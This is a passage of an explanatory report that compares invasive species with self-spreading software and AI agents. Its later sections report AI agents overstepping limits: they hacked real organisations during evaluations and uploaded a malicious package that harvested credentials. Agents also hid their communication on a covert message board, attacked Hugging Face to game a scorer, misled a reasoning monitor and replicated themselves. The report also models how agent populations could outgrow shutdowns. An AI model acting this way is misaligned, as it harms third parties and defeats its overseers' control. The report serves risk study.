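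### The tens rule and its critics

The best-known estimate of how often introduced species become pests is the "tens rule", which Mark Williamson and a colleague derived from British records in the 1980s. Under this rule, about one in ten introduced species becomes established and about one in ten of those becomes a pest, so roughly 1 per cent of introductions produce a pest.

For vertebrates this seems far too low. *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (Jeschke and Strayer, 2005) examined the freshwater fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between the two continents. About half became established and about half of those spread, or about a quarter of all introductions. A later worldwide analysis, *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds* (Jeschke), found that 79 per cent of introduced mammals became established and 63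 per cent of those became invasive, compared with 50 and 34 per cent for birds. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all introductions that became invasive, which is 50 per cent for mammals and 17 per cent for birds.

In *Overestimation of establishment success of non-native birds in Hawaii and Britain*, Rodriguez-Cabal, Williamson and Simberloff (2012) replied that such figures are too high. They compared records for Hawaii and Britain with data from an earlier study, and concluded that unreported failures and a tendency to report invaders more often than harmless species had inflated the success rates at both steps. This is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but it doesn't show that the true figure is 10 per cent. Failed introductions of deer are also harder to overlook than those of beetles, so missing failures may distort the figures less for large mammals than for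 small animals.

The tens rule is also disputed for plants. Pfadenhauer and Bradley's *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (2024) used data on 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants. It found average invasion rates of 17 to 25 per cent of established species, according to *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), a summary from NE CASC, a climate research centre in the north-eastern United States. Rates reached 33 per cent on tropical islands but were only 7.2 per cent in some mainland areas. *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi* cites another review that found little support for the tens rule and proposed 25 per cent for plants and invertebrates.

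These rates for plants are much higher than the 6 per cent in the IPBES assessment, probably in part because the counts require different amounts of evidence of harm. The definitions also differ. Jeschke and Strayer's second step measures spread and Pfadenhauer and Bradley's rate measures harm, so "invasion rate" can refer to either.

The record for Hawaii's garden plants is closer to complete because it includes species that never escaped. *Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders* (Schmidt and Drake, 2011) covers 7,866 ornamental plants grown there between 1840 and 1999. Of these, 420 (5.3 per cent) had established wild populations, 141 (1.8 per cent) had become weeds, and the state listed 39 (0.5 per cent) as noxious. Among the 815 species known to have been in Hawaii for more than 80 years, the shares were higher, at 31, 11 and 3 per cent.

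Time must explain some of that difference, since a plant that arrived in 1990 had only nine years to escape. But Schmidt and Drake had arrival dates for only 3,437 species. About 11 per cent of those had established wild populations, compared with 1 per cent of the undated species, perhaps because botanists more often collect plants that are spreading than plants that stay in gardens. So 31 per cent is probably too high for old introductions in general, and 5.3 per cent is too low a forecast of how many plants will eventually escape.

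In Australia, too, more introduced plants may become invasive over time. *Quantifying levels of biological invasion* cites a count of 26,242 alien plant species there, of which 2,739 were invasive and another 5,907 were likely to become weeds. If that forecast is correct, the invasive share will rise from 10 to 33 per cent without any new introductions, though most of the species will still do little harm.

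Choosing species carefully can also change the rates. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* reports that 61 per cent of the insects and other organisms released against weeds became established, partly because people released them in large numbers. But only 8.4 per cent had any effect on other plants, and 0.8 per cent seriously harmed another plant's population. Most of these organisms are specialists, unlike the wolfsnail.

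### Predators, competitors and islands

Few established introduced species have caused extinctions, but Roy and colleagues find that invasive species contributed to 60 per cent of recorded global extinctions. They attribute 16 per cent to invasive species alone and 44 per cent to invasive species acting together with other causes, such as habitat loss. Invasive species were probably the only cause of most losses on Big South Cape, and one of several causes of the honeycreeper extinctions in Hawaii.

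Introduced predators have been much more destructive than introduced competitors. Sax and Gaines (2008), in *Species invasions and extinction*, concluded that predation by introduced species had driven many island animals extinct, whereas competition from introduced plants had caused few extinctions of native plants. Oceanic islands now have about as many established alien plant species as native ones. New Zealand has roughly 2,000 of each and has lost very few native plant species.

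Competitors still do a lot of damage. In the IPBES assessment, competition accounts for 24 per cent of the documented ways in which invaders harm native species, and predation for 18 per cent. But competitors less often drive native species extinct. A competitor takes light, food or space, so the native species may survive wherever the newcomer grows poorly, such as on thin soil. A predator with other food keeps killing the native animals it meets even when few are left. In the model, a competitor lowers r, and the native species dies out only if r falls below zero everywhere it lives.

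Sax and Gaines also considered a less reassuring explanation, that many native plants are already doomed but have not yet had time to die out. Trees can live for centuries, and seeds can survive in the soil for decades. If this explanation is right, there have been few plant extinctions because most introductions are recent, and the contrast with predators will shrink. The records don't yet cover enough time to settle this.

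Islands account for about 90 per cent of the global extinctions in which invasive species were a major cause, but only 20 per cent of all the documented harm from invasive species. Islands don't seem to be much easier for alien animals to colonise. Jeschke found no significant link between the size of an island or continent and the success of introduced mammals and birds. The difference is in the damage they do afterwards. Island species are naive to many predators and often have no population elsewhere. In the Galápagos, for example, black rats were the only known cause of the extinction of two native rice rats.

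### The American chestnut

Introduced organisms can devastate large, widespread populations as well as small, isolated ones. Around 1900 there were perhaps four billion American chestnuts, growing from Maine to Mississippi. By then a fungus, *Cryphonectria parasitica*, had reached North America from East Asia, probably on imported Japanese chestnut trees. In 1904 staff at the New York Zoological Park noticed that chestnuts there were dying. By about 1950 the disease, chestnut blight, had killed almost every mature tree across the species' range.

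The chestnut blight fungus enters through cracks and wounds in the bark and kills the living tissue beneath. When the dead patch encircles the trunk, everything above it dies. Asian chestnuts evolved alongside the fungus and usually survive infection. Some American oaks can also carry the fungus without dying, and it can live on dead chestnut bark. It therefore persists where its most vulnerable host has become scarce, as Bd and the malaria parasite do.

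A large population gave the chestnut little protection because numbers buy only a modest amount of time. In the first worked example of the constant-kill model, victims declined at 0.5 a year and a population of 10,000 lasted a little over 18 years. Four billion would last

ln(4 × 10⁹)/0.5 ≈ 44 years

This result is close to the actual course of the blight mostly by luck, since the rate was invented and the disease took decades just to cross the tree's range. But at that rate, a population 400,000 times larger lasts only about 26 years longer.

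Still, the chestnut is not extinct. The fungus does poorly in soil, so many root systems survived and keep sending up shoots, though the blight usually kills these before they are large enough to produce many nuts. The simple model leaves out refuges like these roots, which have kept the species alive. But the chestnut no longer functions as a forest tree, and several moths that fed only on it seem to have died out.

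The chestnut shows that an introduced disease can ruin a widespread mainland species, but not that it can easily drive it extinct. A species with a wide range usually has more genetic variation and more places that the invader cannot reach, and Scheele and colleagues found that amphibians with wide ranges declined less. Many of the amphibians that Bd eliminated in Central America were mainland species too, but they often lived only on a few mountains, which were much like islands for them.

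### What people can foresee

A species' record of harm elsewhere is one of the most useful warning signs. Schmidt and Drake tested how well biology alone predicts which plants are noxious. Their model used only seed weight and the number of chromosomes compared with related plants, and it ranked a random noxious plant as riskier than a random other plant 82 per cent of the time. Screening tools for Hawaii and other Pacific islands have exceeded 90 per cent, but they also use the size of a plant's native range or whether it is a weed elsewhere.

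Even an accurate test raises many false alarms when harmful species are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 plants will become noxious, the same 0.5 per cent as in Hawaii, and a test correctly classifies 90 per cent of the noxious plants and 90 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 45 of the 50 noxious plants along with 995 harmless ones, so only about 4 per cent of the plants it flags would have become noxious. The test could still be worth using, because a gardener can plant something else, while a noxious weed may be impossible to remove.

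An introduced species that does great damage in one place may not do so in another. The sea walnut, a comb jelly, contributed to the collapse of anchovy populations in the Black Sea by eating the plankton they depend on. Roy and colleagues report that it has not done this in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea, and that scientists don't fully understand what causes the worst effects.

Governments also use horizon scans, in which experts list harmful species that seem likely to arrive soon. Peyton, Rorke and Aldridge (2026), in *Assessing the success of a horizon scanning approach*, checked a list of 92 species that experts drew up for Great Britain in 2013. Within ten years 31 had arrived. They included 12 of the top 20, or 60 per cent, compared with 26 per cent of the rest, so the ranking had some predictive value. Species were more likely to arrive if they had reached Britain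 before or already lived in more nearby countries. Martinou, Demetriou and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple introductions of invasive alien species on a Mediterranean Island*, report that scans in 2017 and 2019 also predicted several arrivals in Cyprus.

The British test measured whether species arrived, not whether they did the harm the experts feared. A full test would also count harmful arrivals missing from the list. Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *Structural and Conceptual Constraints Limiting Biological Invasion Management to Incremental Wins* that governments rarely compare the results of their tools with what would have happened without them.

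Some models miss known invaders. *Trait-based prediction of disease-vector mosquito invasion potential*, published in July 2026, lists 15 mosquito species that people have already introduced to new regions or that have become established there. Its model rated each of them as unlikely to be introduced, to become established, or both. One is *Anopheles darlingi*, a major carrier of human malaria in the Amazon.

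Time lags make early judgements less reliable. Among 50 alien plants in the Czech Republic, 22 spread without delay, while others began spreading only after 7 to 154 years. A species that does no visible harm in one place for years can also be destructive elsewhere. Haubrock and colleagues describe an alga, *Rugulopteryx okamurae*, that lived in a French lagoon from 2002 without visible effects. In 2015 people introduced it at the Strait of Gibraltar, where it soon smothered reefs.

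A later arrival can also cause an earlier one to multiply. On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, invasive yellow crazy ants greatly reduced the number of native red crabs, and the giant African snail then multiplied. An inspector who assessed the snail before the ants became a problem might reasonably have considered it a minor risk there.

Sun and colleagues are more concerned about species that aren't on any list. Most assessments start with species that are already invasive somewhere, so they tend to overlook those that are hard to identify or have no record of harm. An introduced form of the common reed belongs to the same species as North America's native reeds, so it spread there largely unnoticed until genetic tests distinguished them. DNA in water samples can reveal some hidden invaders earlier, but Sun and colleagues conclude that no existing tool can predict an invasion with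 no precedent.

A list of species known to have done harm elsewhere would have caught only some of the invaders in the table. It could have included black rats well before they reached Big South Cape, and the wolfsnail before its release on Tahiti. The brown tree snake had no record of wiping out forest birds. In 1826 nobody knew that mosquitoes carry malaria, and Bd had no name until the late 1990s.

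People can limit the routes by which species travel without knowing which species will be dangerous. Jeschke and Strayer recommended reducing the total number of vertebrate introductions because so many of the vertebrates that arrive go on to spread. Similarly, fewer shipments of live frogs in the 1970s would have reduced the spread of Bd.

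## Software and AI agents that spread by themselves

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another over a network. The Morris worm of 1988 was the first to do widespread damage on the internet. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released it on the evening of 2 November from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He wanted it to spread widely without attracting attention, to show how poor network security was. The worm did not delete files or corrupt data.

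The damage came from re-infection. Before installing itself, the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy. Administrators could have blocked it by making healthy machines report that they were infected, so Morris had the worm install itself one time in seven even when a machine reported a copy. He underestimated how often copies would try to infect the same machine. After 70 attempts, a machine would have about ten extra copies, all running at once and trying to infect other machines. Within hours many computers were too overloaded to use.

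The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, is a rough estimate because nobody counted them all. The worm could infect only certain computers running versions of the Unix operating system.

Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message that night explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so congested that it arrived too late. Administrators disconnected their machines, while programmers at Berkeley, MIT and Purdue analyzed the worm and distributed fixes. Restarting a computer removed the worm, but the computer could soon be reinfected unless someone had closed the security holes. Most sites recovered within days. An appeals court upheld Morris's conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he meant to enter the computers without permission, but not that he meant to damage them.

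The worm was a secondary agent in this report's sense, since it spread without Morris's help and he could not call it back. But it had only a few ways of entering a machine and could not find new ones, so the same fixes worked everywhere. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. If one way into a machine fails, it can look for another.

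### Claude models on the open internet

AI companies test how well their models can hack by setting them exercises in closed environments. In 2026 some of these exercises reached real systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, three Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that the exercise was a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. By the time of publication, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

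Infosecurity Magazine reported that on 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. The company had found the incident in August and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It reported no other cases as severe.

In one of the four incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which people install most Python software. The model was trying to infect a fictional company in the exercise. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely checks new packages for malware. The package sent back login details from that system, and the model used them to get further into the company's infrastructure.

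Once the package was online, it could harm people the model had no information about, without any further action by the model. But it did not copy itself, so removing it from the repository prevented new downloads.

In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to training failures, because the models had been given false instructions. In September it put more of the blame on the models, which it now says interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and pursued the task recklessly. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, adding stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

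None of the three incidents disclosed in July involved a model copying itself out of Anthropic's control. Each run involved one copy of a model working alone on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no coordination with other agents. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

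### The message board at OpenAI

In a separate incident in July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research found that about 1,200 of them had turned a shared software store into a message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reports that the attacking agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

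Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents worked out how to generate the answers directly, but expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the answers.

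Three hours after the first message on 8 July, 53 agents had posted on the board. During the main attack on 11 July, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active there joined in. OpenAI had started all these agents itself, so the group grew by recruiting existing agents rather than making new ones. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done even with much more time. Some agents, for example, risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that gave the others useful information.

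Closing an earlier message board had not stopped agents from making another. They had begun leaving one another notes in the store in May. An alert led staff to the activity on 27 June, but they were advised that they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July, after agents had gained administrator access, and restarted its tests two days later with a new store. By 8 July, agents had set up a new board. OpenAI says the main model involved had been in training while the earlier board existed, and that this training had reinforced improvised communication of this kind.

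The attack faded partly by chance. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July.

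Wijk and colleagues had six days on site and far more data than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators warn that they may have missed some of the model's errors.

### Tests of self-replication

An AI system replicates itself when it sets up another working copy of itself on other computers without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same definition and has added a test in which agents face repeated threats of termination. A full copy needs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), software to run them and a computer with powerful enough processors.

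Early tests examined separately the skills a model would need to spread by itself. In 2025 *RepliBench*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested seven models on 20 kinds of task, including obtaining computing power and keeping control of it. On 15 of the 20, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. No model could do everything required. For instance, all of them failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use.

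A year later, a test of the whole process succeeded. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told agents to break into a second computer and set up a working AI model there. The results for three generations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI improved rapidly:

| Model | Released | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
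| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% | 15% |

These models could not access their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model, whose weights are public, instead of copying themselves. One of the smaller Qwen models, which needs only a single high-end processor, copied itself in 33 per cent of the runs it did not refuse, and a larger one did so in 19 per cent.

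The copies could also copy themselves. In one trial, a Qwen model spread through three more machines, one after another, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, before the researchers ended the trial. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rates for the three steps were 19, 9 and 6 per cent. If each copy had only one attempt, all three steps would succeed about once in a thousand tries (0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001).

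Air and colleagues made the target computers easy to enter by giving each one a single flaw and no other defences. They also explicitly told the agents to replicate. The results show what the models can do under favourable conditions, but not how often they would succeed against well-defended systems or try without being told to. On whether models would try unprompted, Air and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate when put under operational pressure. Companies have released stronger models since these tests, so the success rates are probably out of date.

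*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of replication. The review found two studies, whose results conflicted. It covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it excludes the later models that have the highest success rates in the table.

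Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy no longer lists self-replication among the abilities that trigger its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and that under OpenAI's policy, tests for self-replication no longer determine whether a model can be released.

### Spreading a prompt instead of a model

Some people who study AI risk have proposed that an agent could spread without copying a model. Many agents consist of a freely available program, a few text files, and a commercial model that runs on an AI company's computers and is reached over the internet. The text files hold the agent's instructions, its memories and a description of its character. To reproduce, such an agent would only need to obtain another server, download the program, copy the text files and arrange access to a model.

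This should be much easier than copying a large model, because the files are small and an ordinary server can run them. But every copy would need stolen access to the model or someone to pay for it. The company that runs the model could also cut off any copies it identified. An agent could avoid that by switching to another company or to a model with public weights, though the public models may be less capable.

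The agents could also rewrite their own files. Versions that were better at spreading would become more common, as in natural selection, except that an agent could make some of the changes deliberately. Many altered versions would presumably work worse than the original and disappear. Commercial models often refuse harmful tasks or stop to ask permission, which would make it hard for a personality to spread by fraud or theft.

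Air and colleagues describe a simpler version that researchers demonstrated in 2024, in which a hostile prompt spread between applications built on language models. The prompt used whatever model each application already had. Air and colleagues also saw agents download Qwen's public weights from the internet instead of copying them from the first machine. So an agent that runs on a public model may not have to copy its weights from one machine to the next.

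### When a group of agents grows

A group of agents that can make copies won't necessarily grow, because people also find and shut down copies. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) modelled the balance between copying and shutdowns in *Ecology of AI Agents*. They count an AI system as a member of the population only if it is running and can help add others, so unused weights on a stolen server do not count. The group can also add members by recruiting existing agents, as happened at OpenAI.

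In the simplest version, the agents work separately. Time passes in intervals, each long enough for one attempt to add agents. An attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ agents on average, and a share μ of all agents is lost in each interval. The growth rate per interval is then

κq − μ

which is positive when q exceeds μ/κ. This has the same form as the constant-kill model, with additions in place of births. As an invented example, take κ = 2 and μ = 0.1. The critical value of q is 0.05. At q = 0.04 the population shrinks by 2 per cent per interval, and at q = 0.06 it grows by 2 per cent. Its size makes no difference, because ten times as many agents make ten times as many additions and suffer ten times as many losses.

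Several of the success rates in the replication tests are well above 0.05, but they cannot simply be used as q because the test computers were unusually easy to enter. Nobody has measured κ or μ for agents outside tests, either. If defenders found half of the copies in each interval, the critical q would rise to 0.25.

In the second version, the N agents make one joint attempt per interval and share what they find. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through branching possibilities. Searching one step deeper multiplies the work by a constant factor, so the depth reached increases only with the logarithm of the work. They assume that each small increase in depth solves the same fraction of the cases that are still unsolved, and that N agents do N times as much useful work as one. The chance of success is then

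p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁)N^(−β)

where p₁ is the chance for a single agent and β measures how much the group gains from collaboration. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

Suppose p₁ is 0.02 and β is only 0.01, so that p(N) = 1 − 0.98N^(−0.01). With κ and μ as before, the results are:

| Agents | Chance of success | Average change per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | −6.0% |
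| 10 | 4.2% | −1.5% |
| 22 | 5.0% | about 0 |
| 100 | 6.4% | +2.8% |
| 1,000 | 8.5% | +7.1% |

The exact threshold is the value of N at which p(N) equals μ/κ, or 0.05:

(0.98/0.95)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 22

Below about 22 agents the population shrinks on average, and above that it grows, although the individual agents are equally capable in both cases.

Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee. In 1932 he and a colleague reported that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. The effect can also cause a small group of introduced animals to die out, because its members may not find mates. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a small group of agents shrinks because it cannot search widely enough.

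The threshold is extremely sensitive to β. In the example, halving β to 0.005 raises the threshold from 22 agents to about 500, and doubling it to 0.02 lowers it to about five. Making each agent more capable also lowers the threshold, to eight if p₁ is 0.03 instead of 0.02.

There are few data for estimating β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents, and got values between 0.025 and 0.069 on a test of exploiting software flaws and between 0.113 and 0.328 on a test of difficult web searches. All of these are higher than the 0.01 in the example, but each comes from only three data points, and neither test required agents to set up other agents. The results are consistent with the formula, but many other curves would fit them as well.

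### Losses, resources and luck

In the model, the share of agents lost stays the same as the population grows, but a larger population should be easier to notice. Suppose each additional agent in the example raises the loss rate by 0.01 of a percentage point, so that μ = 0.1 + 0.0001N. The population then grows only if it starts with about 26 or more agents, and it stops growing at about 620. If each agent adds ten times as much to the loss rate, a population of any size shrinks. Even a modest increase in detection could therefore prevent unlimited growth. But the loss rate could also fall as the population grows, if a larger group were better at hiding or at replacing lost access.

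Defenders may also remove many agents at once. The Morris worm spread freely at first, but its losses rose sharply when administrators started disconnecting machines and installing fixes. At OpenAI, many agents stopped at the same moment. In the collaborative model, a large one-off loss can have a lasting effect. If defenders shut down 180 of 200 agents, the remaining population of 20 is below the threshold and shrinks on average. If the agents work separately and q is above its critical value, a population of 20 grows at the same percentage rate as one of 200.

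This advantage disappears if the survivors keep what the larger group learned. In the model, the chance of success falls as soon as the number of agents falls. But the agents that regained administrator access at OpenAI on 19 July used material that earlier agents had left. Defenders would need to shut down the agents, delete their stored discoveries and change stolen passwords.

Another assumption is that computers never run short. If only 10,000 machines can run such agents, and κ falls in proportion to the share already taken, growth in the example stops at about 5,000 agents. The lower threshold barely changes, because a group of 22 uses hardly any of the machines. In practice, the limit could be low for agents that carry their own weights, since they need powerful processors, but higher for those that copy only a prompt.

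Crawley and Tanaka also tried other forms of collaboration. The threshold is 463 agents in their own main example, but it can rise to 1,714 if coordination takes up some of the agents' effort. If agents in large groups unavoidably interfere with one another, the population grows only when it is between about 760 and 2,610 agents. The population never grows if the gain from collaboration is too small.

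They also assume that one joint success lets every agent in the group add κ others. This could happen if the agents broke into a data centre large enough for all the new agents. If a success instead made room for only two new agents in total, a group could not grow beyond 20 even if every attempt succeeded, because a group of 20 loses two agents per interval. The unlimited growth in the model depends on larger groups gaining more from each success, as well as succeeding more often.

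The equation describes only averages, so chance also matters. In the original example, a joint attempt by 100 agents has a 6.4 per cent chance of almost tripling the group. Otherwise the group loses a tenth of its members. The chance of ten intervals passing without a success is slightly better than even, and that would leave only about 35 agents. But a group of ten could grow to 29 after one successful attempt, so a group below the threshold is not reliably safe.

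Crawley and Tanaka argue that a test with a few agents may not reveal how a much larger group would behave, though they do not claim that any existing group is close to a threshold. They recommend that companies increase the number of agents gradually in controlled environments, measure how the chance of success changes, and repeat this for each new generation of models. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results for groups working on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16 agents.

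## What the extinctions suggest about processes an AI system releases

The extinctions are relevant to AI because of an argument about anything that keeps spreading after somebody has released it:

1. Great harm needs no hostile intent. The crew of the *Makambo* had nothing against the birds of Lord Howe.
2. Once something spreads by itself, the damage no longer depends on how much effort the releaser makes.
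3. The releaser's later goodwill does not stop it.
4. People tend to recognise the harm late, when its cause is already widespread.

If an AI system could release something that spreads as these organisms do, the death tolls of wars and other deliberate violence would be a poor guide to how much harm it could do. Deaths in a war are roughly proportional to the soldiers, weapons and money that governments put into it, and most of the killing ends when the fighting does. But if a process doubles every month, releasing ten times as many copies at the start puts it only about 3.3 months ahead, because 2^3.3 is about 10. If people take an extra year to notice it, they face 2^12, or 4,096, times as many copies. The total damage depends mainly on what eventually limits the spread.

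The First World War killed roughly 20 million people. The influenza pandemic that began in its final year killed 50 to 100 million, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). The virus spread without continued human effort, and nobody could have called it off. A forecast based only on earlier wars would have missed this larger cause of death. The pandemic doesn't show that such harm has no upper limit, however, since more than nine in ten people survived.

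### Who has argued this way

The best-known comparison between AI and extinct species comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). He writes that people didn't hate the West African black rhino but wiped it out because they were more intelligent and had other uses for its habitat and horns. He thinks a superintelligent AI with different goals from ours could destroy humanity in the same way, as "a banal side effect" that we could not predict.

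The rhino illustrates destruction without hatred well, but it fits the rest of the argument poorly because poachers had to find and shoot the animals, and the rhinos could have recovered if the poachers had stopped in time. The rats on Big South Cape fit all four steps much better.

David Krueger, an AI researcher quoted in ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat*, makes a similar comparison with the many species people have driven extinct by changing their environment. He says AI could make the world very hard for people to live in if it came to reshape the world more than people do.

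Both comparisons resemble the argument in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* that people dominate other animals mainly because of their cognitive abilities, so a more capable AI could dominate people. The invasions provide little support for this argument, because the chytrid fungus has no brain and mosquitoes are not more intelligent than honeycreepers. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, also deny that intelligence decides which species die out. They cite the Late Devonian, when the spread of plants may have helped cause a mass extinction of animals. They mean this as reassurance, but it also implies that a process could be very destructive without being intelligent.

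Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, come closer to the full argument. They classify large-scale harm from AI by who caused it and what those people expected. One of their six classes, "bigger than expected", covers AI that its creators did not think would have a major effect on society, such as a research prototype that leaks or that someone repurposes. The extinctions can be classified the same way. The snakes on Guam were "bigger than expected". The chytrid fungus fits "diffusion of responsibility", because thousands of people shipped frogs and no one group was responsible. The wolfsnail was "worse than expected", because officials released it to have a large effect, but the effect was harmful in a way they did not intend. It also comes close to "willful indifference", because some of its supporters knew it would eat native snails.

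In *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which systems reproduce in the open and the best at spreading become more common. They fear that AI is moving towards the second. TechRadar covered the paper under the headline *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*.

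### Software, organisms and businesses

An AI system could release at least three kinds of process, and people would have to stop each of them differently.

Software is the most obvious example of such a process, because AI models have already copied themselves between computers in tests. It can also change faster than an organism, because a program could copy a newly discovered trick directly into its successors, which a frog can't do with what it learns about avoiding a fungus. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, notes that evolving AI could also improve itself by design, without depending on useful mutations.

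An organism designed with an AI system's help would not need a computer to survive, so switching off the AI would not stop it. The most prominent warning about an artificial organism concerns mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the proteins and DNA found in all known life. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack them. If so, people, animals and plants would all be naive hosts, and for any one species the others would act as a reservoir of infection. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and recommended that nobody create them. Their warning was not specifically about AI, but AI that speeds up biological research could make mirror bacteria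 possible sooner.

The third kind is a commercial or institutional process that sustains itself. Critch and Russell describe a fictional "production web", in which companies automate their management because automated competitors are faster and cheaper. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another because people slow deals down. Eventually a group of firms in materials, construction, power, freight and manufacturing can meet all its own needs without human workers or customers. These firms then have no commercial reason to look after people, and they gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Nobody in the story chooses this outcome, and by the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the firms for their basic needs.

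No such web exists. Critch and Russell cite the "flash crash" of 2010 as a real case of automated systems doing harm together. Trading programs from many companies wiped more than a trillion dollars off American share prices within minutes, but people were able to reverse the damage. A production web would be much slower, and more like what *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls accumulative risk, in which many small, connected disruptions build up until society passes a critical threshold.

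In ecological terms, a production web would be a competitor rather than a predator, so people might survive on land the firms had no use for. That land would not protect them if the firms changed something everyone shares, such as the atmosphere.

Some processes could combine these kinds. *Artificial Agency as a New Force in Global Environmental Change* describes hypothetical AI agents that run farms, controlling robotic weeding, watering, fertiliser and pesticides to pursue a single goal. People would have set that goal but would be several steps removed from its effects on the land.

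### Humans are not an island species

Most of the species in the earlier cases lived on small islands or a few mountains and had never encountered anything like the invader. By contrast, more than eight billion people live almost everywhere on land. Even the American chestnut, which was also widespread, is not extinct. The philosopher Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct and predators rarely kill all their prey.

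Boudry is right about most specialists, but the invaders in the earlier cases had other food or hosts. A disease that lived in soil or in many kinds of animal would likewise not need people to survive. People would have no more inherited defence against a truly new microbe than Panama's frogs had against Bd.

A large population also gives less protection than one might expect, because people breed slowly. The world's population has never grown much faster than 2 per cent a year. If we take r = 0.02 in the constant-kill model, an extra death rate of only 5 per cent a year would eventually be fatal if it never fell. But it would take a very long time:

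ln(8 × 10⁹)/(0.05 − 0.02) ≈ 760 years

At an extra death rate of 52 per cent a year, the same calculation gives about 46 years. People would have centuries to respond to the slower process, but only a few years before the faster one destroyed most of society.

The biggest difference between people and the victims in the earlier sections is that people can respond. Unlike the frogs or Guam's birds, they can work out what is killing them, close borders and develop vaccines. They have eradicated smallpox, though no other human disease so far. Small groups could also isolate themselves on purpose.

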